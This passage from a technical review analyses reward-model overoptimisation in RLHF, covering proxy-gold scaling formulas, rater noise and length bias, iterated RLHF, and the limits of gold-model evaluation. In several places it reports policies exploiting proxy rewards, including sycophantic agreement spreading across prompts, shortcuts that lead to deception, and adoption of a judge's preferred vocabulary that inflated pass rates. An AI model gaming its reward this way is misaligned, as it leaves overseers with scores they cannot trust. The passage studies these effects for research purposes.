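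The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ did about equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer the logarithm. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the overoptimisation to an objective with too few constraints. The loss depends only on the recorded answers, so training can shift probability towards answers that nobody has compared. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. The largest showed little or no overoptimisation under one of the three methods, the one that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers.

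Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of training data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold reward that each proxy could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

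In their theory, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$, however strong the optimisation. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. With $p = 1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. The experiments also show slow growth, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%.

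In an experiment from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the share of solutions that passed the proxy check rose to 86%, but the share that passed a separate gold check peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

Other runs show no decline, perhaps because they stop too soon. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using AI judges to pick the better of two drafts. A judge with 32 billion parameters supplied gold ratings on the Elo scale. Raising the optimisation pressure from $\beta = 10$ to $\beta = 500$ increased the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. But the recorded KL divergence, which the researchers had smoothed, was below one nat even at the highest pressure. With a different type of judge, one policy's rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the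 usual Elo scale, that drop means the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one.

### Noise and bias in raters' choices

Two raters typically agree on 60–75% of comparisons, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Suppose all the disagreement came from independent random errors that were equally common on every pair. Raters who err with probability $\varepsilon$ agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, so 60% agreement would imply a 28% error rate, and 75% agreement would imply a 15% error rate.

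The same figures could arise without any errors. If 85% of people always prefer one answer and 15% always prefer the other, two randomly chosen raters also agree about 75% of the time. Repeated judgements by the same person would help to distinguish errors from differences in preference, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available datasets don't reliably identify raters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of disagreement between raters into ten categories and traced most disagreements to factors such as unclear tasks and differences in style. This suggests that most disagreements are not simple noise. A rater who wants a short answer and one who wants a thorough answer can both be right, and collecting more labels does not remove this hidden context.

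Training seems to tolerate many errors when they are random. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The gold reward still grew slowly with the number of comparisons, although the fit was looser. These errors were unbiased by construction, so the experiment didn't test whether training tolerates biased raters.

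The average preference for length can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a mean of 956 characters for preferred answers and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of 1.7%. In most pairs, the two answers were close in length. Preferring a longer answer is also not always an error, because it may contain more of what the user needs.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which model wrote an answer and where the answer appeared explained 19.5% of the variation in people's ratings within a conversation. Adding a dozen measured features of the text raised this to 25.6%. The remaining three quarters include random noise, as well as content and personal taste that the features don't capture.

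The weight on length also changed with the prompt. It was 1.68 rating points higher in conversations about controversial topics and rose by 1.38 points for each additional standard deviation of prompt length. Participants shared these shifts, so averaging over more raters would not remove them. If the preference for length is a bias, a single length penalty would be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

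The effect of length on human preference is also nonlinear. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that human raters tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. A linear reward model trained mostly on moderate differences would keep rewarding extra length even where raters tend to prefer the shorter answer.

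Reinforcement learning can exploit this kind of extrapolation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), it made answers much longer than those in the reward model's training data. With one reward model, it also greatly increased the use of headers, bold text and lists. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), Singhal and colleagues attributed much of the measured gain from preference optimisation to length. But when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to direct preference optimisation, the policy still overoptimised.

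Style biases differ between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that structured formatting was common in MultiPref and chatbot arena data (above 60%) but not in PRISM (below 30%). A reward model trained on PRISM therefore has fewer chances to learn a preference for formatting.

Developers can turn some biases into noise. In the *Cheems* study, GPT-4o served as an additional rater and tended to prefer whichever answer came second, while humans showed no clear preference for either position. If a developer shuffles the order of the answers, a preference for the second position no longer depends on any property of the answer, so it acts like a random flip and averages out with more data.

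### What training does instead of exact tilting

Exact tilting is impractical for a language model. Khalaf and colleagues explain that choosing even the next token would require a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. Their method can come close by sampling a random number of answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The number of answers is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If scores are uniformly distributed, the method needs at most 0.007 nats more than exact tilting to reach the same average proxy reward.

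In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$k$ selection, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. They point out that a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. A solvable model's prediction for a given proxy gain may therefore transfer better than its prediction for a given KL divergence.

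The KL penalty also worked differently in training than in theory. Exact tilting gives the highest proxy reward for a given KL divergence, and the penalty did raise the proxy reward at each divergence. But it did not raise the gold reward, which depended only on the divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

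The theory predicts the direction of a change better than its size, as the earlier forecasts for edited reward models showed.

Liu and colleagues describe treating each prompt separately as a common simplification in RLHF methods. This creates another problem, because a network's shared parameters can carry an error from one prompt to another.

Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives agreement with the user an extra point on 10% of prompts and correctly subtracts 0.05 points on the rest. The reference policy agrees 30% of the time on every prompt. If training could adjust each prompt separately, at $\beta = 10$ the policy would agree almost always on the faulty prompts and 21% of the time on the others. If a single parameter controls agreement on all prompts, the average reward for agreeing is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.055$, so the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e^{0.55}$ and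 the policy agrees 43% of the time on every prompt. The shared parameter limits the excess agreement on the faulty prompts, but it also raises agreement on the other prompts, where the proxy correctly penalizes it.

Real networks fall between these extremes. In the arithmetic experiment on sycophancy, models that learned to follow mostly correct suggestions also followed wrong ones. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking cites evidence that shortcuts learned on one task can carry over to others and lead to deception. But short training runs with leaky programming tests did little harm, and no single trick worked across problems. How far an error spreads seems to depend on whether the same behaviour earns undeserved reward on many prompts.

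Similar spreading can occur without any change to the network. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose shared instructions were revised automatically. After one revision adopted the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Proxies that change during training

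Most of the solvable models leave the proxy alone while the policy adapts to it. Developers often collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model instead, a practice called iterated RLHF. The 2022 formula gives a prediction for this. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and the constants stay the same, the total gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

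Retraining thus adds $b\,d\log k$. The second round contributes $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small, 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats. After four rounds that restarted from the reference policy, the gold reward stayed positive even at large distances. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained.

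This agrees with the formula's diminishing returns, but the experiment does not match the formula's assumptions. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting from the reference policy each time, whereas the formula assumes that the distances add up. Pooling also gives later reward models more data, but this cannot fully explain the improvement, because using only the latest comparisons helped too. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover, and the formula does not include this lasting damage.

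The distances in this experiment are also a reason not to read KL divergence literally. With normally distributed rewards, an exactly tilted policy that had moved 200 nats would have gained 20 standard deviations of proxy reward.

Retraining could also introduce new errors. Wahi cautions that a defence that works when a policy adapts to a fixed evaluator may fail when the policy and evaluator change together, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues argue that repeated adaptation can stabilise the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them. Wolf and colleagues' experiment was not designed to reveal such blind spots in the source of the labels, because the same gold model supplied the labels and measured the outcome.

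Even an unchanged judge can become less useful as the policy's answers change. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained with the direct judges reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another test, training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

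The researchers could not measure how accurate the judges were on the policies' own stories, so they could not confirm that drift was the cause. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods. The earlier experiment with an answer key showed that drift is not inevitable.

### Another model as the truth

Gao, Aouad, Wolf, Raychev and their colleagues all measured success with a gold reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4. This makes large experiments affordable, but it measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. If both have the same fault, the experiment won't reveal it.

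In the earlier example, the designer wants accurate, brief answers, but the raters prefer longer ones. If the gold model also scores longer answers higher and a proxy learns those scores perfectly, the proxy and gold rewards rise together while the true reward falls.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the overoptimisation that can arise when people choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A gold model trained on those choices would give such answers high scores, so gold-model experiments are better evidence about scarce data and distribution shift than about biased raters.

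In the story-writing experiment, the gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but it was not checked in this way on the stories that the policies wrote. When a different judge compared stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it preferred those from the direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases. The 95% interval for that share runs from 42% to 63%, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the gold ratings. The second judge also came from the same model family as the gold judge, so their preferences may be similar.

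In a setting where the direct-answer judge had won, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak gold rating began with the same line. A judge that is shown two stories at a time can't detect repetition across a whole collection, but a regular reader would notice it.

### The assumptions compared

The table gives the main evidence for and against each assumption. The last column describes how predictions based on the assumption go wrong when it fails.

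| Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against | Error in the prediction if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward error is normal and independent of true reward | Scores of common reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts | Gold reward peaks and falls in several experiments | Too optimistic under strong pressure |
| Raters' errors are random | Gold reward still grew with more data when 33.6% of labels changed | Most disagreements have identifiable causes; the preference for length depends on the prompt | Too optimistic about collecting more data |
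| Raters' bias is linear in length | Raters tend to favour longer answers at moderate differences | The preference reverses at very large differences | Bonus for very long answers too large if the reward model learns the reversal |
| Training reaches the exact tilted policy | Forecasts of direction were right; selection from many draws comes close | Reinforcement learning moves less at a given $\beta$ and gains less per nat | Too much change at a given $\beta$; too much gain at a given divergence |
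| Prompts are separate problems | Errors from leaky programming tests did not spread in short runs | Learned agreement carried over to wrong suggestions | Too little error on sound prompts; possibly too much on faulty ones |
| The proxy is fixed | One judge stayed close to an answer key for 100 steps | Iterated RLHF reduced overoptimisation | Too pessimistic if new labels are sound; too optimistic if they reinforce blind spots |
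| The gold model gives the true reward | 79% agreement with votes on human-written stories | An inconclusive second judge; stories with the same opening line | Too optimistic about faults that the proxy and gold model share |
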